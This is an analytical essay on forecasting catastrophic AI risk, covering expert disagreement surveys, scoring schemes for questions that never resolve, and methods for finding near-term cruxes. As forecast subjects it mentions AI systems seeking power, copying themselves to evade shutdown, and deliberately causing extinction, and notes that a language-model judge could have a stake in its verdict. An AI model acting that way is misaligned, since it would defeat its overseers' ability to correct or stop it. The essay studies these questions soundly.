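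Misunderstanding seems unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group described the other's case much as the other group had. Both groups reported that skeptics doubt theoretical arguments without real examples and think it would be very hard to kill everyone, and that concerned participants worry that companies have strong incentives to be careless. One skeptic, writing in the other side's voice, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". The two sides had also noticed that skeptics were multiplying the probabilities of the many things they thought had to go wrong for extinction, while concerned participants were multiplying those of the many things they thought had to go right for survival.

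Listing an argument is easier than appreciating its strength, though, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Three of the concerned participants and one skeptic were dissatisfied with the other group. A harder test would be to give outsiders both sets of summaries and ask them which side wrote each one. The skeptics also had more exposure to the opposing case, because the project gave them extra reading on AI risk and sessions with outside experts. That makes it more striking that their views moved so little, but there is less evidence that the concerned participants had heard the best case against them.

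Different expectations for the next few years explain little of the disagreement. The best question the participants found that resolves by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, on average. This is partly because a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later, so someone at 0.1% shouldn't think there is more than a 10% chance that she will one day be above 1%. The researchers also asked about one event at a time, so they don't know how far several surprises in a row would have moved people.

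Disagreements about the longer run mattered more. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among skeptics and 88% in the concerned group), but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450. Skeptics also gave a 20% chance that such AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

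The researchers then asked when the broader set of bad outcomes might happen over the next 1,000 years. This set included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
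| At any time in the 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, not 30%, because each is a separate median. The totals are still far closer together than 20% and 0.12%, which suggests that much of the dispute is about the timing and severity of bad outcomes.

The two sides still disagree widely. The broader set combines extinction with miserable survival, and the groups may have had different parts of it in mind. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12% and the skeptics' was 0.02%, a factor of 600. But for a large fall in wellbeing by 2100 because people misuse AI, the skeptics gave 4% and the concerned group 2%. Disagreement about whether anyone would survive doesn't fully explain the gap on extinction, because the concerned group also gave 32% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, while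 the skeptics gave 1%.

The remaining disagreement may come from broader differences in outlook. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants tended to start from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Concerned participants also put more trust in long theoretical arguments. If a panel of experts chosen by the concerned group agreed that someone had solved the alignment problem in principle, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, and the median skeptic's wouldn't change.

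This explanation fits the correlation between forecasts of different risks in the XPT, but it is hard to test because almost any disagreement that remains after discussion can be attributed to worldview afterward. A better test would measure people's views on slow change and theoretical argument before they discuss AI, then check whether those views predict who changes their forecasts.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

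*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full design of the Queensland and MIT survey, a Delphi study. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Each expert rated only the areas of risk they claimed to know, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each area, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming no additional measures against AI risks and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

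In later rounds the experts saw anonymous comments and charts of the group's answers, and could revise their own answers. The survey form already contained their earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easier to leave them unchanged. In total, 214 people completed the three rounds. The paper's main text gives no figures for how much the ratings changed between rounds, so readers can't tell from it what the discussion added to an ordinary survey.

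In the survey, 18 of the 24 areas carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no additional measures are taken. The average probability was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (21%). The area closest to the running example is AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, which the survey's description linked to power-seeking. It averaged about 17%, falling to 9% with pragmatic measures. That figure measures expected harm, so an expert could be sure that AI systems seek power by default and still give a low answer because she thinks people will contain them.

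LEAP's far lower figures for 2030 needn't contradict these numbers, because its threshold is much higher, at about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues' top level begins at one million deaths, about as many as occur worldwide every six days from all causes, or at $100 billion in losses, less than a thousandth of annual world output. Their scale covers ten kinds of harm, so a catastrophe needn't involve any deaths. It could also be several countries losing power, a total surveillance state, or a worldwide breakdown of trust in which people can't discern facts. An expert could consistently give 20% to a catastrophe on this scale and 0.1% to LEAP's question.

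The summary statistics also differ, with Saeri and colleagues reporting means and LEAP reporting medians. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the mean is 10.8% and the median is 2%. The difference matters for Saeri and colleagues' results because their experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to give the worst severity level. They set a standard for consensus on who is responsible for each risk and who is vulnerable to it, but not on severity. It would therefore be wrong to report that "experts agree that 18 risks have a 10% chance of catastrophe."

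The 18 figures also cannot be combined into one, because the areas overlap heavily. For example, an attack with a pathogen that AI helped to design could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the areas were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if a single event accounted for the catastrophes in every area, it would be no more than the highest figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn against inferring it.

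### What agreement would show

Suppose five people start at 1% and each has seen a different, independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each reports about 2%. If they share their evidence, the odds double five times and all five should end up near 24%. If they had all seen the same piece of evidence, the discussion should leave them at 2%. So unlike conformity, sharing information doesn't generally pull people toward the average of their first answers.

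If a group settles on its original average, its members may have had nothing new to share, or they may have copied each other. A group that moves beyond its original range hasn't necessarily learned anything, because like-minded people often talk each other into more extreme positions. Delphi's anonymity removes the pressure to please a particular person, but members who see a chart of everyone's answers can still follow the most popular one.

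Organizers could test whether people are responding to each other's numbers or reasons by showing a random half of the group only the others' numbers and the other half only their reasons. If the numbers alone produced just as much convergence, the arguments contributed little. Following the numbers can be sensible when other people know more, but the final answers then contain fewer independent opinions than there are respondents. Organizers should therefore publish the answers people gave before the discussion alongside the final ones. Otherwise, a narrow spread at the end could make the group look much more certain than its evidence justifies.

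### What lasting disagreement shows

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's theorem that if rational people start with the same credences, and their current credences and rationality are common knowledge, those current credences must be identical. When a disagreement lasts, at least one of these conditions has failed, but we can't tell which from the theorem alone. It is especially doubtful that people start with the same credences about AI risk, because they have no common record of similar events to draw on.

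People who interpret the evidence in the same way can remain far apart if they start from different probabilities. If one person starts at 0.1% and another at 20%, and both learn something that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, they should move to about 1% and 71%. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 70 even though both updated correctly, so a widening gap is not a sign that someone refused to listen.

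Scientists don't change their minds easily, even when they can run an experiment together. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, all of which had led to a publication or were close to one. About 34% said that views had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said that people don't change their minds much, but "just open them a little wider". Participants in the AI project had no experiment that could settle the question, so the fact that their views changed little in eight weeks is weak evidence of bad faith on either side.

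When disagreement lasts, a record of which considerations each side thinks are decisive is more useful than a compromise estimate. Lasting disagreement doesn't imply that the truth lies in the middle, and a compromise between 20% and 0.12% might be a number that nobody in the project believed or gave reasons for.

The disagreement may matter less for some decisions than one would expect from the numbers. Several skeptics described their forecasts as worryingly high. One argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both are far above what anyone should accept. A government deciding whether to act at all might not need to know who is right, but a funder comparing the risks from AI and pandemics would.

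## Paying for honest answers when no outcome arrives

The XPT's organizers could not pay anyone in 2022 for being right about extinction by 2100, so they rewarded people for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts, which are known as soon as the survey closes. Economists and computer scientists have designed many similar schemes, which pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's. The money arrives within days or weeks, so payment doesn't depend on reaching a distant deadline or surviving a catastrophe.

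The guarantee of honesty is weaker, though, when other people's answers stand in for the outcome. Honesty is then at most an equilibrium, meaning that it pays best if everyone else is honest too, whereas under a proper scoring rule it is a forecaster's best policy whatever anyone else does. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of these schemes, found only sparse and generally weak evidence that they improve people's answers, and does not yet recommend them for science, policy or business. Most are so complicated that researchers struggle to explain them to participants, which also makes them hard to test.

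### Paying people to agree

An obvious scheme is to pay two people whenever their answers match. In 2004, von Ahn and Dabbish built a computer game on this rule to get labels for images. The rule works for common knowledge but not for knowledge that few people share. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better by typing "lynx", because her partner probably can't tell one species of lynx from another.

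The same thing can happen with evidence about power-seeking. Suppose reviewers read records of an AI system at work and say whether it sought power it did not need. It did so in 10% of the records. Reviewers notice signs of it in 80% of those records and mistakenly see signs in 20% of the others. A reviewer who sees signs should think there is only a 38% chance that a second reviewer saw them too. If she is paid for matching the second reviewer's answer, she should say no.

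Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, removes this temptation. The organizer treats each report as a forecast of the other reviewer's report and scores it with a proper scoring rule. A "yes" counts as a forecast that the other reviewer has a 38% chance of saying yes. A "no" counts as a forecast of 22%, which is the right figure for someone who saw no signs. Under Brier's rule, the reviewer who saw signs expects a penalty of 0.237 if she says yes and 0.265 if she says no, so she does best by telling the truth.

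To work out the 38% and the 22%, the organizer must know how common power-seeking is and how often reviewers miss it or see it where it is absent. The reviewers must all accept the same figures, an assumption called a common prior. Their impressions must also be correlated, because a second report can't be used to score the first if the two are unrelated.

Even when all this holds, the reviewers can get lower penalties if they all say no without reading the records. Each "no" then counts as a 22% forecast of something that never happens, and the penalty is 0.047. Honest reviewers receive an average penalty of 0.187, about four times as much. Theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium, since no reviewer gains by being the only one to tell the truth.

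In 2014, Gao and colleagues had online workers play a very simple peer prediction game over many rounds. The workers soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than honest ones. A control group that received a flat fee was more truthful. Lehmann points out that the game was unusually easy to exploit and that honesty took no effort, which favored the flat fee. People who have to spend a week studying a question may not bother if they earn the same either way.

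### Many questions or just one

One remedy is to reward reviewers for how often their answers to the same question match, minus how often their answers to different questions match. In the example, honest reviewers agree about the same record 68% of the time, and their answers about two different records match 62% of the time, a difference of about 6 percentage points. If everyone always says no, both figures are 100% and the difference is zero.

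Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, tested a scheme of this kind, called correlated agreement, on 891 online workers who forecast 18 events over a week. They paid some workers by Brier score once the events resolved, paid others daily based on other workers' forecasts, and paid two groups a mixture. Daily payments made people update their forecasts more often, but not more accurately. The plain Brier score and a version with daily feedback on how a worker ranked against peers were generally among the best for accuracy. This is weak evidence about long-run forecasting, since the longest wait was a week. According to Lehmann, every group's average error was also worse than random guessing would have produced.

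The remedy also needs several questions of the same kind. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) studies payments that a person can never raise by distorting her reports and that average zero when the reports are unrelated. It proves that with three or fewer shared questions, any payment that meets these conditions for every possible relationship between two people's impressions must average zero for everybody. Four yes-or-no questions are enough to avoid this. If the number of questions varies, the average number can fall below three, but that doesn't help an organizer who has only one question. A laboratory could pay reviewers this way for reading hundreds of similar records, but the general claim about power-seeking has no similar claims to compare it with.

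### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, proposed in 2004, works on a single question and doesn't require the organizer to know the common prior. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Her own answer then earns

ln(actual share who gave that answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if few people gave it.

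Suppose 30% of a large group say yes to the power-seeking claim, and the average prediction was 20%. A "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. A "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13, although most people gave that answer. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for someone who predicted 30% and −0.03 for someone who predicted 20%.

Honest answers should pay best because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the claim will usually expect more believers than a disbeliever does. So she expects the average prediction of that number to be too low, which would make "yes" pay more. A disbeliever expects the opposite.

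This argument fails if people start from different priors. Suppose a safety researcher believes the claim but knows she works among unusually worried people. She expects only 15% of the group to say yes, and thinks the average prediction will be 20%. She therefore expects "yes" to earn ln(0.15/0.20) = −0.29 and "no" to earn ln(0.85/0.80) = 0.06, so she would score better by lying. Lehmann notes that published data often show respondents with very different priors. Researchers could check for this using the serum's two questions, but Lehmann found no study that reported doing so.

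The serum also requires a large group and a short list of answers, so an organizer who wants probabilities has to offer ranges such as "under 1%" and "1% to 10%". That can produce strange payments. When Zhou and colleagues used it for energy prices, experts who predicted that one price would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, would have earned high scores, while those who chose the range in between would have lost points. Like peer prediction, the serum also has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as the honest one.

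Most experiments with the Bayesian truth serum have tested people's trust in the experimenter rather than the scoring formula. The formula is hard to explain, so researchers usually assure people that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, because it depends on that trust and would work equally well without a formula. The assurance does seem to have a modest effect. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who were giving away real money donated 44% of their earnings, while those answering a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. With the assurance, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec gave no assurance but showed people their scores after every answer. Participants gradually stopped claiming to recognize made-up names, which is some evidence that the formula itself encourages honesty.

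Results on philosophical questions, which resemble the power-seeking claim more closely, are mixed. Schoenegger found that the assurance changed the answers to four of seven questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect. It is also unclear whether the changed answers were better. The serum's theory assumes that everyone has noisy evidence about the same truth, but people who disagree about what "by default" means are judging different claims.

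### The surprisingly popular answer

The same two questions can be used to choose an answer rather than to pay people. In 2017, Prelec and colleagues proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted. Suppose you ask a group whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes. They expect nearly everyone to agree, while the 40% who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. The average prediction might then be that 75% will say yes and 25% will say no. Since 40% actually say no, the rule picks "no", which is correct.

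The researchers found that the rule was right more often than a majority vote. Wilkening and colleagues later reproduced that finding, but in their own study the rule did not significantly improve on majority voting. The rule works when a minority knows something the majority doesn't and can also predict what the majority will say.

If 30% of researchers say yes to the power-seeking claim when the prediction was 20%, the rule would count the claim as true even though 70% said no. The minority may have read important arguments that the others missed. But worried researchers may also be more common than their colleagues realize because they keep quiet about it at work, and the numbers would be the same either way. The rule also doesn't give a probability, so a funder can't learn from it whether "yes" means 51% or 99%.

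### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring depends on the quality of the participants. The organizer recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close her forecast comes to the other group's median. Karger and colleagues (2022) argue for using it on questions about humanity's survival. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the method and reports its main test.

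They imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a serious model. They win a large prize if all three answers match. Any of the three numbers could become the group's answer, since nobody gains by being the only one to change. But suppose Anna always builds a serious model, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does. If they also expect serious models to lead everyone to the same number, they can win only by building one too.

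The last condition fits AI risk poorly. Carlsmith's reviewers worked carefully through the same premises, yet their estimates differed by a factor of more than a million. Bob could do months of honest work and still have no idea what number Anna will reach.

A forecaster may also think the other group is wrong. If she believes the risk is 10% but expects the other group's median to be 2%, she earns the most by reporting 2%. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize, so they report a weighted average of their own estimate and the one they expect from others. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she will report 2.8%. A bigger prize encourages more work but pulls her report further from what she believes. Karger and colleagues reply that they see little reason to expect bias from people with strong records. This is reasonable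 for elections and oil prices, where those people earned their records, but less so for human extinction.

The scheme can also discourage people from using what only they know. Someone who has read an important article in an obscure language has an incentive to ignore it if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But if they mostly read the same sources and behave like three independent readers, that chance rises to 0.9³, or 73%. To prevent laziness and cheating, the organizer can require visible contributions to the discussion, keep team membership secret and use more than two teams.

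In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested whether the incentive works on questions whose answers could be checked. After exclusions, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten questions about the end of that month, covering subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for bonuses based on Brier scoring against the real outcomes, and another for bonuses based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. The table gives errors in standard deviations, with the control group's average set to zero and lower numbers meaning smaller errors.

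| How people earned a bonus | People | Median error, best guess | Median error, whole range | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters, Brier scoring | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as real outcomes for best guesses, and both did significantly better than the lottery. It did slightly worse on the measure that used all of each person's percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. That difference may not mean much, because the measure adds up the squared distance between each percentile and the truth, which penalizes people for admitting uncertainty. If the true temperature is 75 degrees, someone who gives percentiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 gets an error of 1,125, while someone who enters 80 five times gets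 125.

A more serious objection, from Lehmann, is that the method is supposed to have two similar groups predict each other, but these participants were predicting superforecasters. They probably regarded the superforecasters' answer as a better guide to the truth than their own, so trying to match it was nearly the same as trying to be right. Experts on AI risk have no panel they all defer to. The experiment is good evidence that people make an effort when they expect someone to compare their answers with a respected standard, but much weaker evidence about two groups of equals, who might also be better at colluding.

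In a second study, Karger and colleagues did use two similar groups, each with a dozen skilled forecasters, to estimate how 13 policies or bundles of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The groups produced similar estimates, which shows that the procedure is workable and that skilled forecasters can anticipate each other, but not that the estimates were right.

Another experiment supports the idea that peer-based pay increases effort. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked people to guess which of two boxes of marbles was the real one, and let them do a tedious task to see a marble from the real box. People who bet on the answer did the task most often, people on a flat fee did it least, and people whose pay depended on other participants' choices fell in between.

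### Markets that settle themselves

In a self-resolving prediction market, a later trader's forecast takes the place of the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues have traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and then give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If a trader moved the forecast from p to q, and the last trader's forecast was r, she earns

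r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A trader who moves the forecast from 10% to 20% earns 0.085 if the last trader says 25%, and loses 0.037 if the last trader says 10%. She earns nothing for repeating the previous forecast, which removes the main attraction of the lazy equilibrium in peer prediction.

The last trader has seen everyone else's forecasts, so she should be the best informed. But a trader near the end might mislead her, and would have a reason to try, because agreeing on a confident forecast pays more than agreeing on an uncertain one. The last few traders therefore receive a flat fee. Earlier traders have little influence on her forecast because the information that came after them outweighs theirs. If the market has a 2% chance of closing after each forecast and the last ten traders get the fee, it will average 50 traders, and each will have about an 18% chance of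 receiving the fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the traders are rational, have a common prior and hold independent information about the truth. The last condition is the hardest to meet for AI risk. If the traders have all read the same few essays, the fiftieth trader knows hardly more than the fifth, so the final forecast is little better than the earlier forecast it is supposed to check.

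They call for experiments on the design, but so far researchers have tested simpler, related designs. Ahlstrom-Vij had people trade on the share of black balls in an urn, and found that markets that closed at random and paid the closing price were as accurate as ordinary ones. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have noticed which market they were in. Slamka and colleagues compared several such self-resolving markets with an ordinary one among 78 people. The self-resolving markets did slightly worse, and none beat chance on yes-or-no questions.

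### Paying for evidence

A price doesn't show why traders hold their views. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying traders for evidence as well as forecasts. A trader's payment depends on a multiplier that falls as good evidence accumulates, and whoever adds evidence receives the difference. Suppose the market is at 50% and a trader's evidence lowers the multiplier from $100 to $90. She earns $10 × ln 2, or $6.93, whichever way the market resolves and without betting on either side. At a price of 5%, the same contribution would earn about $2 on average, because traders are already fairly sure of the answer.

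If no outcome will ever arrive, the evidence itself settles the market. The main example is which of several language models is best at some task, where each piece of evidence is a test question that a model gets right or wrong. Once enough evidence has come in, a lottery picks the winning answer, with better-supported answers more likely to be drawn. The design uses a lottery because a strict majority rule would let a trader decide the result by holding back a few pieces of evidence.

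The lottery makes it hard to read the price as a credence. A temperature setting controls how much luck affects the result. At a temperature of 1, a trader who holds a tenth of the evidence can move the chance of "yes" by no more than 5 percentage points by withholding some of it. But if each piece of evidence supports either yes or no, "yes" would win 73% of the time when all the evidence was for it and 27% of the time when all the evidence was against it, so nobody could express a credence of 2%. At a temperature of 0.1, 60% support gives "yes" an 88% chance, but the limit on manipulation rises to 50 points. Hossain and colleagues accept that the prices describe how the market will resolve, and note that a sponsor can analyze the collected evidence separately.

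Somebody also has to check the evidence. Peer prediction is unsuitable because the reviewers may be traders with money on the result. Hossain and colleagues would use a language model as the judge and let people stake money to challenge its decisions, but they concede that the model remains a single point of failure. For the power-seeking claim, the model might also have an interest in the verdict. It would have to decide which side each piece of evidence supports, and people already disagree about that for results such as GPT-4o's refusal in Thorstad's test.

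### Predicting a judge's verdict

An organizer can also name a trusted person who will study the question later, and pay forecasters for predicting that person's conclusion. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a trial with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in popular books. She chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that Britain's legal climate favored industry more than continental Europe's did. Forecasters predicted the probability she would assign to each claim after researching it for about 45 minutes. She then researched eight of them, chosen at random.

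Random selection makes this affordable. An organizer could ask about 100 claims and have the judge study only ten, and forecasters would still have a reason to work on all 100 because they don't know which ten will be chosen.

The average forecast of 19 people with an interest in forecasting scored about −0.5 on a logarithmic scale, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute guesses, made at the start, scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event a 5% chance. A group of online crowdworkers also scored about −4, but nobody had told them who the judge was. The forecasters predicted her considered opinion much better than she had, although part of the gain may have come from averaging several forecasts, which widens the range.

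Including participants' time, the forecasts cost an estimated 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, and most of their value came from the first two predictions on each claim. Before deciding, she also read the forecasters' sources and arguments, with their opinions removed, so the forecasters could have influenced the verdict they were predicting.

The method suits conceptual claims because a judge can weigh an argument that no event will settle. A sponsor could ask what a particular philosopher will think of the power-seeking claim after three months of study, and pay out within the year. But the forecasts would depend heavily on which philosopher was the judge. If it were Thorstad, even a forecaster who was sure of the claim should give a low number. Choosing the judge at random from a varied panel after the forecasts are submitted would reduce this dependence, but the forecasts would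 still predict the panel's views. Reporting them as the probability of the claim would repeat the mistake in LEAP's first report on its scenarios.

### Knowing the crowd or knowing the truth

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the XPT participants who best predicted other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If people who predict others' views well also tend to predict events well, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers.

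Some evidence supports that link. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that similarity to other forecasters can identify talented ones before any question has resolved, and Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include such measures in their survey of ways to spot skill early. Lehmann describes a method that scores forecasts against outcomes where these are known and against the group's combined forecast where they are not. In two past tournaments, it predicted people's final accuracy better than their record to date did, although its advantage shrank as more questions resolved. All of this evidence concerns questions that resolve, where the crowd's average is usually close to the truth, and nobody knows whether the same is true of forecasts about extinction.

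The XPT result could also arise without any skill. Suppose everyone assumes other people think as they do, and the group's median is 1%. Someone who believes 0.2% predicts a median of 0.2% and misses by 0.8 percentage points, while someone who believes 20% misses by 19. Because probabilities can't go below zero, people with low estimates can't be far from a low median, so they look like better judges of the crowd. This explanation fits the finding that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts.

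Researchers could check this by repeating the exercise with a worried crowd. At the 2026 safety summit, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 25%. If the people who best predicted that group's answers also gave unusually low estimates, it would suggest that they had some insight. If their estimates clustered around 25%, they probably just resembled the people around them. Researchers could also compare participants who hold the same view, and test whether those who predict others well do better on questions that resolve.

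### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose that nearly every expert says about 5% because they read that figure in surveys, but the evidence supports 0.5%. An expert who works this out would be the most accurate in the group but get the worst reciprocal score. In a self-resolving market, she would lose money by moving the price to 0.5% if later traders moved it back. The same would happen if the evidence supported 40%. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because comparing their answers can't reveal an error they all share, and two groups drawn from the same community will agree closely whether they are right or wrong.

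An organizer can reduce this problem by asking for beliefs and predictions separately. Respondents would first state their own credence for a flat fee, then predict the other group's median for a bonus. The expert in the example could answer 0.5% to the first question and 5% to the second without losing money. The flat fee gives her no financial reason to think hard about her own answer, but it also gives her no reason to disguise it, and the gap between her two answers shows that she knows she disagrees with the group. Drawing the two groups from different communities would also help expose a bias that only one of them has.

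Choice-matching, which Cvitanić and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses some evidence from outside the group. Respondents answer the unresolvable question and forecast something that can be checked. They earn money for the accuracy of their own forecast and for the average accuracy of the forecasts by everyone who gave the same answer to the unresolvable question. Someone who believes that AI systems seek power by default might expect others who believe this to be better at forecasting next year's incidents. If so, she expects to earn the most by saying what she believes, because her payment then depends partly on their accuracy.

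The two questions must be clearly connected in respondents' minds. A study in Warsaw paired willingness to pay for solar panels with support for reforestation. Only 54% of respondents thought the two went together, and up to 25% thought people who wanted one would want less of the other. AI risk poses a similar difficulty, because concerned and skeptical forecasters often expect much the same from the next few years. If both groups forecast next year's incidents equally well, a respondent would earn the same whichever answer she gave about power-seeking.

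## Finding near-term questions that bear on the claim

Choice-matching works only if respondents see a link between the claim that will never resolve and a question that will. Such a link is useful even when no money depends on it, because people can revise their views on the claim once the question resolves. For example, someone who wonders how many people climate change will have killed or displaced by 2100 (the ultimate question) can ask how warm the world will be in 2040 (a proxy question). A proxy question is a crux for someone if its answer would change their credences about the ultimate question.

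### Today's credence is an average

Write U for a yes to the ultimate question and C for a yes to the crux. The rule that today's credence should equal the probability-weighted average of the credences a person expects to hold later then becomes

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and says she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if that happened. To be consistent, she must lower it to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%, if it doesn't.

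The rule also means that the more likely a forecaster thinks C is, the less C can raise their credence in U, since P(U | C) cannot exceed P(U) / P(C). Alice, who thought C was 35% likely, could not go above 57% after it happened without contradicting her other forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues used a survey form that checked each answer against this limit and prompted people to revise any that broke it. Rosenberg and colleagues asked only for the credence in U if C happened and calculated the credence if it didn't. They still had to drop thirteen forecasts, 2% of the total, as incoherent.

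*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends keeping inconsistent answers, because a crux must be informative if thinking about it changed someone's mind. But this can make an irrelevant crux look informative. Suppose someone gives the claim a 10% chance, thinks about a crux, and then says 13% whichever way the crux resolves. The crux is irrelevant by her own account, but the post's formula would give it 1.4% of the highest possible score, which is more than most real cruxes get. Asking her to restate her overall credence first avoids the problem.

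### Measuring how much an answer matters

A good crux has to be reasonably uncertain, and its answer has to make a difference. Value of information (VOI) combines the two by measuring how far the answer is expected to move a credence in the ultimate question. Both of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects on cruxes measure the distance between a new credence p and an old credence q by

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

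This is the improvement in logarithmic score that someone who now believes p expects from reporting p instead of q. VOI is the average of the two possible distances:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)).

Statisticians call this quantity the mutual information of the two questions. With base-10 logarithms, Alice's credence moves a distance of 0.0080 if the answer is yes and 0.0027 if it is no, so the VOI is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045.

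That number means little without a comparison. The best conceivable crux would tell Alice for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Its VOI equals the entropy of the ultimate question, a measure of her present uncertainty:

−0.2 log 0.2 − 0.8 log 0.8 = 0.217.

Her crux is worth 0.0045 / 0.217, or 2.08% of the maximum. The base of the logarithms cancels out of this percentage.

Even questions that most people would call important get scores that look small as a percentage of the maximum. If someone gives the claim a 50% probability and expects a question's answer to move her to either 60% or 40%, the answer will give her 2.9% of the information she would get from learning for certain whether the claim is true. If she expects to move to 75% or 25%, the figure is 19%.

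Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The raw measure ranks the second change higher, with a distance of 0.0015 against 0.00017 for the first. Dividing by the maximum reverses the order, giving 4.9% for the first change and 0.8% for the second. The choice between the raw and divided measures matters when comparing people who disagree as much as these participants did. In raw VOI, a perfect oracle is worth about 70 times as much to someone at 25% as to someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly sure of the answer.

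### Whether an answer would bring people together

A question can be a crux for two people even if answering it wouldn't reduce their disagreement. Value of discrimination compares their current disagreement with the disagreement they should expect after the crux resolves. If their credences are a and b, Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement as D(a, b) + D(b, a), the sum of what each would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right. To find the expected disagreement, they calculate this sum for a yes and for a no, then weight the results using a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a yes. A positive value means the disagreement should shrink.

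The main example pairs a skeptic, called Blake, with a concerned participant, called Yael. Their crux is whether evaluators will find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Catastrophe by 2100, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

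The compromise estimate of the probability of a yes is 22%, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, one point less than today. On the logarithmic scale the gap shrinks by 5.35%, hence the finding that the best shared crux would close about 5% of it. A yes would push the two further apart. The expected convergence comes entirely from the more likely case, in which evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes slightly less worried.

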